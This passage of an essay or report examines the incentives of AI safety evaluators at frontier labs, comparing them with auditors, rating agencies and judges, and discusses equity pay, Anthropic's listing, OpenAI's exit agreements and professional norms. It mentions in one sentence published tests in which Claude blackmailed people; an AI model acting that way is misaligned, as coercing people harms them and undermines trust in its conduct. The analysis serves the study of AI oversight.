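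A lab could reduce these distortions by continuing to study a postponed model until someone had confirmed or explained the fault. The evaluator who reported the fault would then be shown to be right or wrong, as she would after a launch.

### When a company pays for its own inspection

Auditors and credit-rating agencies take money from the companies they check, and have long defended this by pointing to their reputations. This is a serious argument. In a 1990 case about the audit firm Ernst & Young, the American judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that two years' fees from one client were far less than the firm would lose if people thought it hid fraud.

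The same reasoning applied to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit. The total was equal to roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue the following year, which was about $9.3 billion. Andersen still approved misleading accounts. After the scandal, clients left, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it collapsed in 2002, three years before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Enron's business mattered far more to the Houston partner who ran the audit than to the firm as a whole, and the people who made the decisions would bear only a small part of the damage to the firm's reputation.

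Clients punish auditors who get caught. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, studied ChuoAoyama, a large Japanese firm that regulators suspended in 2006 over its audit of the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of its clients left, in a country where auditors faced little risk of lawsuits. But much of the damage came after the fraud was public and a regulator had acted.

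Rating agencies provide a more direct test, because in 1974 Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors for its bond ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterward, its ratings rose to match, even though both agencies had a reputation to protect throughout. The increase came among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

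Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to huge numbers of mortgage securities. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Investors couldn't easily check such complicated products, and a few banks brought the agencies a lot of repeat business. Regulations also required many investors to rely on ratings, whatever their opinion of them, and the same three agencies still dominate the market.

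*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency in this position. In this model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, an agency with a good enough reputation will inflate its ratings, because it can withstand some loss of trust.

Reputation alone has therefore been a weak safeguard when one client matters a lot to the person making the judgement and mistakes take years to surface. American regulators also impose rules on auditors, who can't own shares in their clients or, since 2002, sell them many kinds of consulting. An outside AI evaluator depends more on each client than Andersen did, since only a handful of labs can give it access to the most capable models, and an evaluator on a lab's staff has only that lab as a client.

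### Who sees a safety researcher's work

Managers see more of a lab evaluator's work than anyone else does, and they are also waiting for the model to launch. If they were the only people judging her work, her career concerns would mostly strengthen commercial pressure.

A safety researcher's reputation also matters to rival labs, because they may hire her. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures cover technical research staff of all kinds, and moves by safety staff may follow a different pattern.

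An evaluator who can easily change employers has some independence, since a manager who dislikes her findings can't end her career. But rival companies have launch dates too, so they may hesitate to hire someone known for stopping releases, even if they admire her skill at finding faults. Some contracts also delay moves. DeepMind has kept some staff from joining competitors for months after they quit, and some senior researchers for a year on full pay, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A researcher who spends a year away from the newest models will have little recent work to show.

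Rival labs occasionally see one another's methods directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models. People who do the same job at another lab are a demanding audience, but here they examined models that were already available rather than a decision about whether to release one.

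The wider audience of peers has grown very quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers accepted by a group of AI conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Far more people can now recognise good safety research, and no single lab controls the credit they give researchers. They give it mostly for published discoveries and methods. An evaluator who spends 20 careful hours finding nothing, or who persuades her managers to delay a launch, usually has nothing to publish.

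### What labs let researchers publish

Labs also influence that credit by deciding what their researchers can publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and was holding back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that DeepMind blocked others altogether, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad and some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, which might have seemed hostile. One researcher complained that such a ban destroys careers. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

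Zeki's researchers think these publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to recruits. In 2022–23, DeepMind accounted for 49% of the hiring of researchers and advanced engineers across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Current and former staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so it is unclear how much the rules mattered.

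*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports what current and former lab staff said about their freedom to publish safety work. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. Another former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company later disbanded, had been mostly free to publish. Two senior researchers at Anthropic described considerable freedom, and one said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, although not all of it was published.

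These are a few people's impressions, and the Anthropic researchers were talking about their own employer. The author is confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves but is much less sure why. He or she thinks ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most of it.

An OpenAI executive expressed a similar preference for solutions when responding to concerns about the company's economic research. *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that, according to four people who spoke to WIRED, the company had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings on AI's economic effects, and that this contributed to at least two departures. In a memo quoted by Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that OpenAI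 should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it puts the technology into the world and must take responsibility for the outcomes.

That is a reasonable thing to ask of a company, but a poor test of an evaluator's work. The missing log entries are a problem with no solution and, at first, no explanation. If her lab judged her by this standard, she would do better to study a fault she already knew how to fix.

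Unpublished work can still earn some credit. The former OpenAI employee who described the Superalignment team said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help labs in the same area. Informal sharing favours researchers with well-connected friends, and it probably earns more credit for a clever technique than for a warning that colleagues have promised to keep confidential.

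Funders of outside research and the general public see even less, and may misread what they see. After Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, a reader of the LessWrong post complained that news articles had vilified Claude and so punished the one company that was open about such results. Few newspaper readers can tell whether a lab that reports more faults has worse models or better evaluators.

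Nonprofit evaluators who work inside labs are a more promising audience, because they can read what staff evaluators write. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told employees not to discuss some subjects with them, including the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Staff may also hesitate to talk to these evaluators. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, and one of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders.

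## Company shares and the judgement of safety staff

An evaluator who worries about her reputation may understate or exaggerate a danger, depending on what her audience believes. If she owns shares in the lab she is evaluating, she usually has a financial reason to understate it. In 2024, Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued that labs should pay risk evaluators in cash rather than shares.

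Scholl notes that labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. The shares would probably lose value if the lab stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose huge sums by doing it. Paying these people in cash would remove the conflict of interest. Scholl considers this a very basic failure, since earlier debates about AI risk concerned far more elaborate precautions than changing how staff are paid.

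### Whether caution lowers the share price

Labs pay safety staff partly in shares, as OpenAI's January 2026 job advertisement showed. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet has many other sources of income, so a delayed model would probably cost them proportionally less than it would cost OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic's filing warns investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its ordinary shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School predicts that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, giving investors reasons to pressure the company.

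But releasing a faulty model can also lower the share price. Suppose a two-month delay would lower it by 2%, while a launch followed by a public scandal would lower it by 10%. Shareholders are better off with the delay if the chance of a scandal is above 20%. An evaluator who owns shares then has a financial reason to report the fault but, as with the nuclear reactors, only if the fault would soon cost the company money.

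The share price also can't fall below zero, however much the model harms other people. If the model killed everyone, her shares would be worthless, but so would a cash salary, so owning shares gives her no extra reason to be careful about that risk. Scholl's second premise is therefore weakest for ordinary faults that customers would soon notice, and strongest for the severe and uncertain dangers that risk evaluators mainly exist to find.

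### What a warning costs the person who gives it

The amount an evaluator can expect to lose by reporting a danger depends on three things:

expected loss = (value of her shares) × (fall in price after a delay) × (chance that her report causes the delay)

The table applies this to a junior evaluator and a head of safety, using invented figures. A short delay might lead to a 2% fall in the value of the shares, while a 30% fall might follow if the lab had to stop training more capable models altogether.

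| | Value of shares | Chance that her report causes the delay | Expected loss if the price falls 2% | Expected loss if the price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior evaluator | $1 million | 5% | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Head of safety | $20 million | 90% | $360,000 | $5.4 million |

The head of safety's expected loss is 360 times as large, because she owns 20 times as many shares and her opinion is 18 times as likely to decide the matter. Many people would accept an expected loss of $1,000 to give an honest opinion, but fewer would accept one of $360,000, especially in a doubtful case such as the missing log entries, where they could sincerely tell themselves that the danger was small.

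Founders have much more at stake. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company. At the initial public offering price of $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion. A delay that lowered the price by 2% would cost each founder about $400 million on paper. Scholl's argument therefore applies more strongly to the executives who receive a warning than to the tester who writes it. If a lab paid its testers in cash but its executives in shares, most of the conflict of interest would remain.

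The formula may overstate the loss from a short delay, because an evaluator who doesn't sell until the price recovers loses nothing. It also leaves out the shares she would forfeit if she lost her job. If $240,000 of her shares have not yet vested and her report carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss from that risk alone is $12,000. A junior evaluator may lose much more by annoying her manager than from a fall in the share price.

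### Whether people can tell that money sways them

Some shareholders doubt that these sums affect them. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one Anthropic employee said they had often argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. They had also found it easy to pledge half the shares to charity, and reasoned that someone strongly influenced by equity would put far more effort into avoiding tax.

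The employee thought that friends, colleagues and a stable, prestigious job distorted people's views much more than equity did, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much as equity.

Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced. A third reader suggested that anyone whose judgement could be swayed by equity was wrong for the job. The reply was that it will rarely be obvious that human survival is at stake in a particular decision, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

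Evidence from other occupations supports the sceptics. Standard & Poor's raised its bond ratings after it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and industry-funded drug studies reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies do. But these findings concern organisations, which can select staff and suppress results as well as influence individual judgement, so they don't show how much owning shares changes a particular person's opinion. The employee could be right that social pressure is stronger, but that wouldn't make the shares harmless, and a lab can change how it pays staff more easily than it can change their friendships.

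### What a cash salary leaves in place

An evaluator paid entirely in cash can still lose her job if she displeases her employer. Carlsmith points out that someone without equity may avoid making trouble to protect a salary. Job security would reduce this problem, but changing the form of pay would not.

She may also have other investments that rise and fall with the AI industry. Carlsmith owned such public shares before joining Anthropic, and notes that employees influence the value of their employer's equity much more directly than the value of other companies' shares.

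Charitable giving can also create a conflict of interest. The Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their shares expected colleagues to give much larger sums to similar causes. Without any equity, this employee would still have had 99% as much charitable reason to want the company to succeed. An evaluator who is paid in cash and lives modestly could therefore still hope that a launch goes well, because her colleagues' donations would benefit charities she cares about.

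Cost is a weaker objection to Scholl's proposal, which covers only risk evaluators. One participant in the discussion of the proposal estimated that mid-level technical staff at large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year for a thousand staff, but only about $30 million for 50 risk evaluators. The lab would also have to define who counts as a risk evaluator, and people might hesitate to move into or out of a job with a different kind of pay. Defining the role could be useful anyway, because the lab would have to say whose judgement it relied on.

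### Warnings against one's own interest

Some people argue that evaluators *should* own shares. If an evaluator recommends a delay that will cost her a lot of money, her colleagues can see that she means it. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is credible because a person who didn't mean it would be unlikely to accept the loss.

An evaluator with a large shareholding in her company may give more reliable warnings but also withhold more of the warnings she should give. Suppose labs test 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 80 of the dangerous models and 180 of the safe ones, so about 31% of her warnings are correct. An evaluator with a large shareholding warns only when the evidence is very strong, flagging 40 dangerous models and 20 safe ones. About 67% of her warnings are correct, so her colleagues are right to take each one more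 seriously. But she clears 60 dangerous models, while the evaluator paid in cash clears 20.

In this example, the shareholder's warnings are more convincing because she keeps the weaker ones to herself. Her reassurances are less convincing for the same reason, and a lab that wants to launch a model is usually looking for reassurance. Owning shares also makes her warnings less convincing than it otherwise would if everyone knows that she cares little about money, although that reputation may itself give her credibility.

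A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that an employee could be more persuasive inside the company by pointing out that everyone in the room, including the speaker, would lose money. But outsiders can't easily tell what benefits a lab. Many already believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they may suspect that a shareholder is advertising. The reader thought it better to have no financial stake when speaking to outsiders.

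Another argument for giving evaluators shares is that it keeps them inside the group. Colleagues may feel more loyalty to an evaluator whom the company treats as a normal employee, and may respect an expensive decision more if it comes from a fellow insider. They might dismiss an evaluator who is paid separately as a member of a rival "AI safety" group. But Akerlof and Kranton's work on identity implies that an insider may also be less willing to embarrass the company.

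One critic replied that a lab should estimate the risk objectively and then take the action it decided on in advance. The critic argued that if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, the lab's system for managing risk is already broken. The person who had raised both arguments for shares agreed, but expected labs to have broken systems in practice. They still thought labs should pay risk evaluators in cash.

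### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for taking the shares

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. When Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, he accepted that the conflict of interest was real. It could bias his beliefs about the evidence, or lead him to prefer what was good for shareholders even if he saw the evidence clearly. He thought the problem was greatest among the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence.

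He still wasn't willing to give up the money casually, partly because he could donate it. He also listed financial security, the freedom to change career, the ability to fund his own projects, time, help for his family and perhaps the cost of raising children. Some of these would help him do good, but he said he also cared about the ones that wouldn't.

His plan was to accept the equity for now, talk to colleagues and friends, and give it up later if his role, his influence or his view of the drawbacks changed. He would also try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. That would make it easier to resign, but the plan relies on him to notice when his judgement has changed, and he would have to decide whether to give up the equity while the conflict of interest was already affecting him.

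Carlsmith separated his own choice from four questions about policy:

- Should frontier labs pay all their employees in cash, so that nobody has this conflict?
- Failing that, should they pay safety staff in cash, while keeping their total pay comparable with other employees'?
- If labs do neither, should they pay safety staff substantially less than everyone else?
- If labs change nothing, should people expect safety staff to give up their equity voluntarily and take a very large pay cut?

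Paying everyone in cash would best protect decisions about release, because it would include the executives who make them. It would also be the most expensive option and would remove a reason for staff to stay. Scholl proposes the second option, which is cheaper and doesn't make safety staff bear the cost of their own independence.

Lower pay for safety work would be harder to defend. Carlsmith warns that it would put off strong researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, a group he thinks may include many of the best people. A lab that relied on its mission alone to recruit would lose these researchers to better-paid work on making models more capable.

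Relying on staff to give up their equity voluntarily has a different weakness. The people most likely to do it are those who care least about money, whose judgement the shares were least likely to affect. A voluntary norm could still help outsiders by identifying a few people with no stake in the company, but it would do little about bias among those who kept their shares, including the people whom the shares affect most.

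### Shares that pay only if AI turns out well

Another participant in the 2024 discussion suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely and massively improved people's lives. An evaluator could then profit from a good outcome without profiting from a reckless launch.

Her incentives depend on how the condition is worded. If she is paid only when her own lab succeeds, she still gains by helping it stay ahead of its rivals, but if any lab's success counts, she has no financial reason to prefer her employer. Either way, somebody has to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI has turned out well, and everyone who holds the equity will want them to decide that it has.

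The new contract also differs from ordinary shares less than it seems, because neither would be worth anything after a true catastrophe. It would change her incentives mainly for outcomes in which AI makes the company rich but leaves other people worse off.

Each decision would also have only a tiny effect on her expected payout. If the award were $5 million and postponing a faulty model raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points, the delay would add $500 to that payout. If she also owned $1 million in ordinary shares and the delay lowered their price by 2%, she would lose $20,000. Windfall equity would therefore have to replace ordinary shares.

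Another proposal was to pay evaluators nothing until credible evidence proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. This would exclude competent people without savings. Evaluators who were short of money would also be easier for others to influence, and those whose lab didn't pay them properly might accept rewards from someone else.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on the third day of trading. Employees of a private company see a new valuation every few months at most, but Anthropic's employees can now watch their shares change in value by the minute.

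NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity between them. That is an average of about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million for the other employees if the total includes the founders' stakes. Early employees probably have far more than the average and recent recruits far less.

A stock market listing should eventually make it easier for an evaluator to sell her shares. In a private company, she can usually sell only when her employer arranges it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic offered to buy shares from people who had been with the company for at least two years. They could sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

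For now, the rules restrict sales. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. Canelakes adds that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An evaluator who decided in December 2026 that she wanted no stake in the company might therefore have to keep most of her shares for months.

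The trading plans make it harder for staff to profit from inside knowledge, because an evaluator who finds a serious fault can't quickly sell her shares before others hear of it. But she also knows from the plan when bad news would cost her most. If she is due to sell $500,000 of shares on 1 March, a 5% fall in late February would cost her $25,000, while the same fall on 2 March would cost her nothing on those shares. American securities law requires her to act in good faith after she makes the plan, but it would be hard to prove that she extended testing by a few days to protect the sale rather than to be careful.

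Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They must also wait longer than most employees before they can sell, up to a year from 18 November.

The pledges reduce what the founders personally stand to gain, but each founder still has about $4 billion at the offer price. If the price then fell by 2%, a founder would lose $80 million and the charities would lose $320 million. A founder who cares about those charities therefore still has a reason to care about the share price beyond personal gain.

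The same is true of the company's scheme for employees, in which about half the staff take part. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares can send $4 million to charity, and a 2% fall in the share price would cost the recipients $80,000. The match greatly increases what charities receive from a pledge, but also what they lose if a delay lowers the share price.

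Shares also carry votes. The Straits Times reports that the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on important corporate matters. A separate trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of its seven directors. NPR explains that shareholders can dissolve this trust if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Tallarita sees a risk that founders and employees would side with each other against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. An evaluator's colleagues could then use their shares to weaken the trust, the body most likely to support her.

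Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. The founders' control over votes gives them more power to keep that promise than most executives have. No one can know whether they will keep it at a cost of several hundred million dollars each until they face that choice.

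### OpenAI's exit agreements

A fall in the share price usually costs an evaluator only part of the value of her shares. But in 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had threatened some departing employees with the loss of all the equity they had earned.

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in the online magazine Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The company therefore had financial power over former employees as well as current ones.

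Someone with $1 million in vested equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it all by speaking out has an expected loss of $50,000, compared with $1,000 for the junior evaluator who might cause a 2% fall in the share price by delaying a launch.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he hadn't known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban had been mutual, and apologised for acting so late (NBC Los Angeles).

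*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from soon afterwards, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements. Some had gone on to work in AI policy or safety evaluation, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. At that time, only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. It was hard to tell whether the others were still bound, because one former employee noticed that his release from the ban on criticism did not clearly allow him to mention that the ban had existed. He asked for permission to mention it and received it.

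The threat may have had less effect than its size suggests. A former employee working at the evaluator METR had signed the agreement, and had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest. They did not recall fear of a financial penalty influencing any decision. The greater obstacles to criticism were confidentiality agreements, the wish to appear neutral, and the informal ways labs could make life harder for critics or their colleagues, such as becoming less willing to collaborate on research.

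Carlsmith notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, once used secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since stopped using and no longer enforces. These episodes show why an evaluator should consider the conditions attached to her shares as well as their price.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave up his unvested equity. His resignation became famous as an example of putting safety before money, though it did not involve an employer ignoring a risk evaluator's finding.

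Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model develops its basic abilities, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved to safety research only a week before he left. His resignation post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

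Axios' *Scoop* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. In an interview, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

His resignation shows that the prospect of valuable shares doesn't always keep people quiet, but not how often it does, because someone who stays silent for another two months doesn't make the news. He had been at Anthropic only briefly, and a researcher with years of unvested grants would have had more to lose. Axios points out that others who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years, and presumably left after their shares had vested.

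Coxon cited his forfeited shares to answer the suspicion that warnings from lab staff are marketing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. His warning also criticised OpenAI, whose shares he still owned. That criticism put his own money at risk, but he might also have gained if trouble at Anthropic helped OpenAI.

Coxon gave up money when he left Anthropic, but this didn't convince everyone. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes critics who saw his departure as part of a coordinated effort to obtain regulations that would favour the largest AI companies. Coxon rejected the label of whistleblower because he thought he had only said publicly what researchers were already saying privately.

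### Share-ownership rules for auditors, officials and judges

In several occupations, rules would have made Carlsmith's choice for him. The American ban on auditors owning shares in their clients covers the people who carry out the audit, their close family, those who supervise them and other partners in the same office. It applies even if the shares are worth very little.

Federal officials face a more flexible rule. It is a crime for most of them to take part personally in a government matter that would affect their finances, though regulations exempt some small holdings. To comply, an official can step aside from the matter or sell the investment. Some agencies also bar staff from owning shares in companies they regulate. An official who has to sell can often postpone the tax on the gain by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Some people who move from labs into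 government or independent evaluation already have to give up their lab equity, as a commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out.

The rule for federal judges is the strictest. A judge who owns even one share in a company must step aside from any case in which that company is a party, and the parties can't waive the requirement. A share owned by the judge's spouse or by a young child at home counts too. Nobody thinks a judge would change a ruling over one $83 share, but a strict rule is easier to apply than one that asks judges to decide how much money would sway them.

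In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had broken the rule against hearing cases that involve companies in which they or their families own shares. They had heard 685 such cases since 2010, and many of them said that they had overlooked the holdings or misunderstood the rule. Auditors have also broken their rules on independence. In 2000, an inquiry for the American securities regulator found more than 8,000 violations at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, where almost half of the partners had reported at least one.

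These precedents support Scholl's proposal, but they concern people who judge a company from outside. Internal auditors and quality engineers commonly own their employer's shares, and their colleagues would probably find a ban odd. An evaluator at a lab is also an employee, but the case for treating her more like an outside auditor is that the public has few other ways to find out whether a new model is dangerous.

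Stepping aside over a conflict of interest would work less well in a lab than in a court. A judge can pass the case to a colleague who has no conflict, but nearly all of an evaluator's colleagues also own shares in the lab. For evaluators to step aside, the lab would need at least a few qualified people with no equity.

Such a rule would also need a way to check compliance. Reporters discovered the judges' violations by comparing court records with the financial disclosures that federal judges must file every year. Outsiders have no comparable list of what a lab's evaluators own.

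## Whether AI safety researchers have professional norms that hold under pressure

Auditors and judges who break the rules on share ownership may have to answer to a regulator or a court, but AI safety researchers have no licence that could be revoked. They may still have norms, as unlicensed translators can, and several gave up good jobs in 2026 because of their beliefs about AI. How much those norms would support an evaluator in the week before a launch depends on the same conditions as in other occupations.

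### Training and a shared outlook

People enter safety research from machine learning, computer security, policy and other fields, with no shared degree or exam. Some take a fellowship in which experienced researchers supervise them for a few months. That is long enough to learn a method, but much shorter than a surgeon's or judge's training.

The field has also had little time to produce senior members. Bilal Chughtai, who left Google DeepMind's safety staff in September 2026, entered the field only in early 2022, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn were 27, 28 and 32.

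Many safety researchers share an outlook. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found a close-knit community with its own jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. People who share a fear of AI may work hard because of it and still not know how many test runs are enough. People who think alike may also overlook the same faults.

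Older safety professions have had little influence on at least one lab. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026. He had not met enough people there with expertise in aviation or nuclear safety, according to The AZB's *David Robinson Quits OpenAI, Warns AI Industry Is Moving Too Fast*.

### Standards on paper and in practice

In a July 2026 paper, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research. To see whether the principles could be scored, Navaie applied them to eight influential papers. Each paper got 0 if a practice was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if the paper met the standard. The table shows the averages of those scores.

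| Principle | What researchers would have to do | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Release enough code and data for others to examine the claim, or explain what they withhold and who can see it | 0.6 |
| Full reporting | Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding, conflicts of interest and special access | 0.0 |
| Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to the evidence | 1.0 |
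| Independent verification | Have another team try to reproduce or break the main result | 0.6 |
| Care of materials | Keep documented, numbered versions of data and models | 0.4 |
| Adversarial testing | Say who might attack the system and how, test it systematically, and report the results | 0.5 |
| Account of uncertainty | List assumptions, unknowns and ways the result could be wrong | 0.0 |
| Relevance to decisions | Say what the finding does and doesn't imply for people who rely on it | 1.0 |

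The two papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation, which are closest to a risk evaluator's work, scored well on adversarial testing but zero on transparency, full reporting and independent verification.

In a separate pilot, Navaie looked for simpler signs of good practice in ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. If a quarter of safety papers cited one, a random sample of ten would include none of them only about 6% of the time. The pilot would miss many checks, though, because a paper can't cite a replication published later.

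Both samples are small, and one person did most of the scoring. The eight papers date from 2017 to 2023 and don't represent the field. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in the paper's own figures, three of the four groups received partial credit. The safest conclusion is that safety researchers commonly admit limitations in print and less commonly arrange for someone else to test their claims. Navaie calls the code a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that following it improves research.

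The code would still help the evaluator with the missing log entries. It applies all eight principles to claims that people use to justify releasing a model, so she would have to list the anomaly among the unknowns, and another team would have to test her main conclusion. If a manager complained, she could point to the code instead of defending her own caution.

Under the code, her lab could show sensitive material only to vetted outsiders or release it later, as long as it publicly recorded what kind of material it had withheld and when it would reconsider. The people who approved the restriction would sign the record by name.

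A lab that adopted these rules on its own would bear a cost and delay that its rivals avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences reject important safety claims that don't meet the standard, and that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. A lottery would select some of the claims for independent testing, so that a lab couldn't offer only its strongest ones.

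### Exclusion, time and job security

A conference can damage a researcher's reputation by rejecting a careless paper, but it can't stop the researcher from approving models for release at a lab. Most pre-release testing never reaches a conference. Only the employer can remove an evaluator from her job, and American companies can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so she has far less protection from dismissal than a judge.

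An evaluator also needs time to do what the norm requires. Robinson described a culture of "perpetual sprints" at OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The AZB reports that he had considered staying to push for change but thought fundamental reform was difficult when people moved so quickly from one project to the next. An evaluator working at that pace may sincerely intend to return to an anomaly and never do so.

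Managers can also weaken a safety team by moving it. In 2026, Google decided to transfer its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. These predictions were plausible, because a team that no longer works beside the people who build a model may hear about problems later, even if everyone keeps their job.

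Agreed standards are the condition for a strong norm that AI safety research comes closest to meeting, but the field has proposals rather than settled rules.

### Hiring people who believe in the mission

A lab that can't rely on professional norms can try to hire people who already care about safety. Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if its stock fell to zero. Candidates at least learn from the question that the company might put safety ahead of its share price. But they lose nothing by giving the answer the company wants, and few people can predict how they would feel about losing a fortune they don't yet have.

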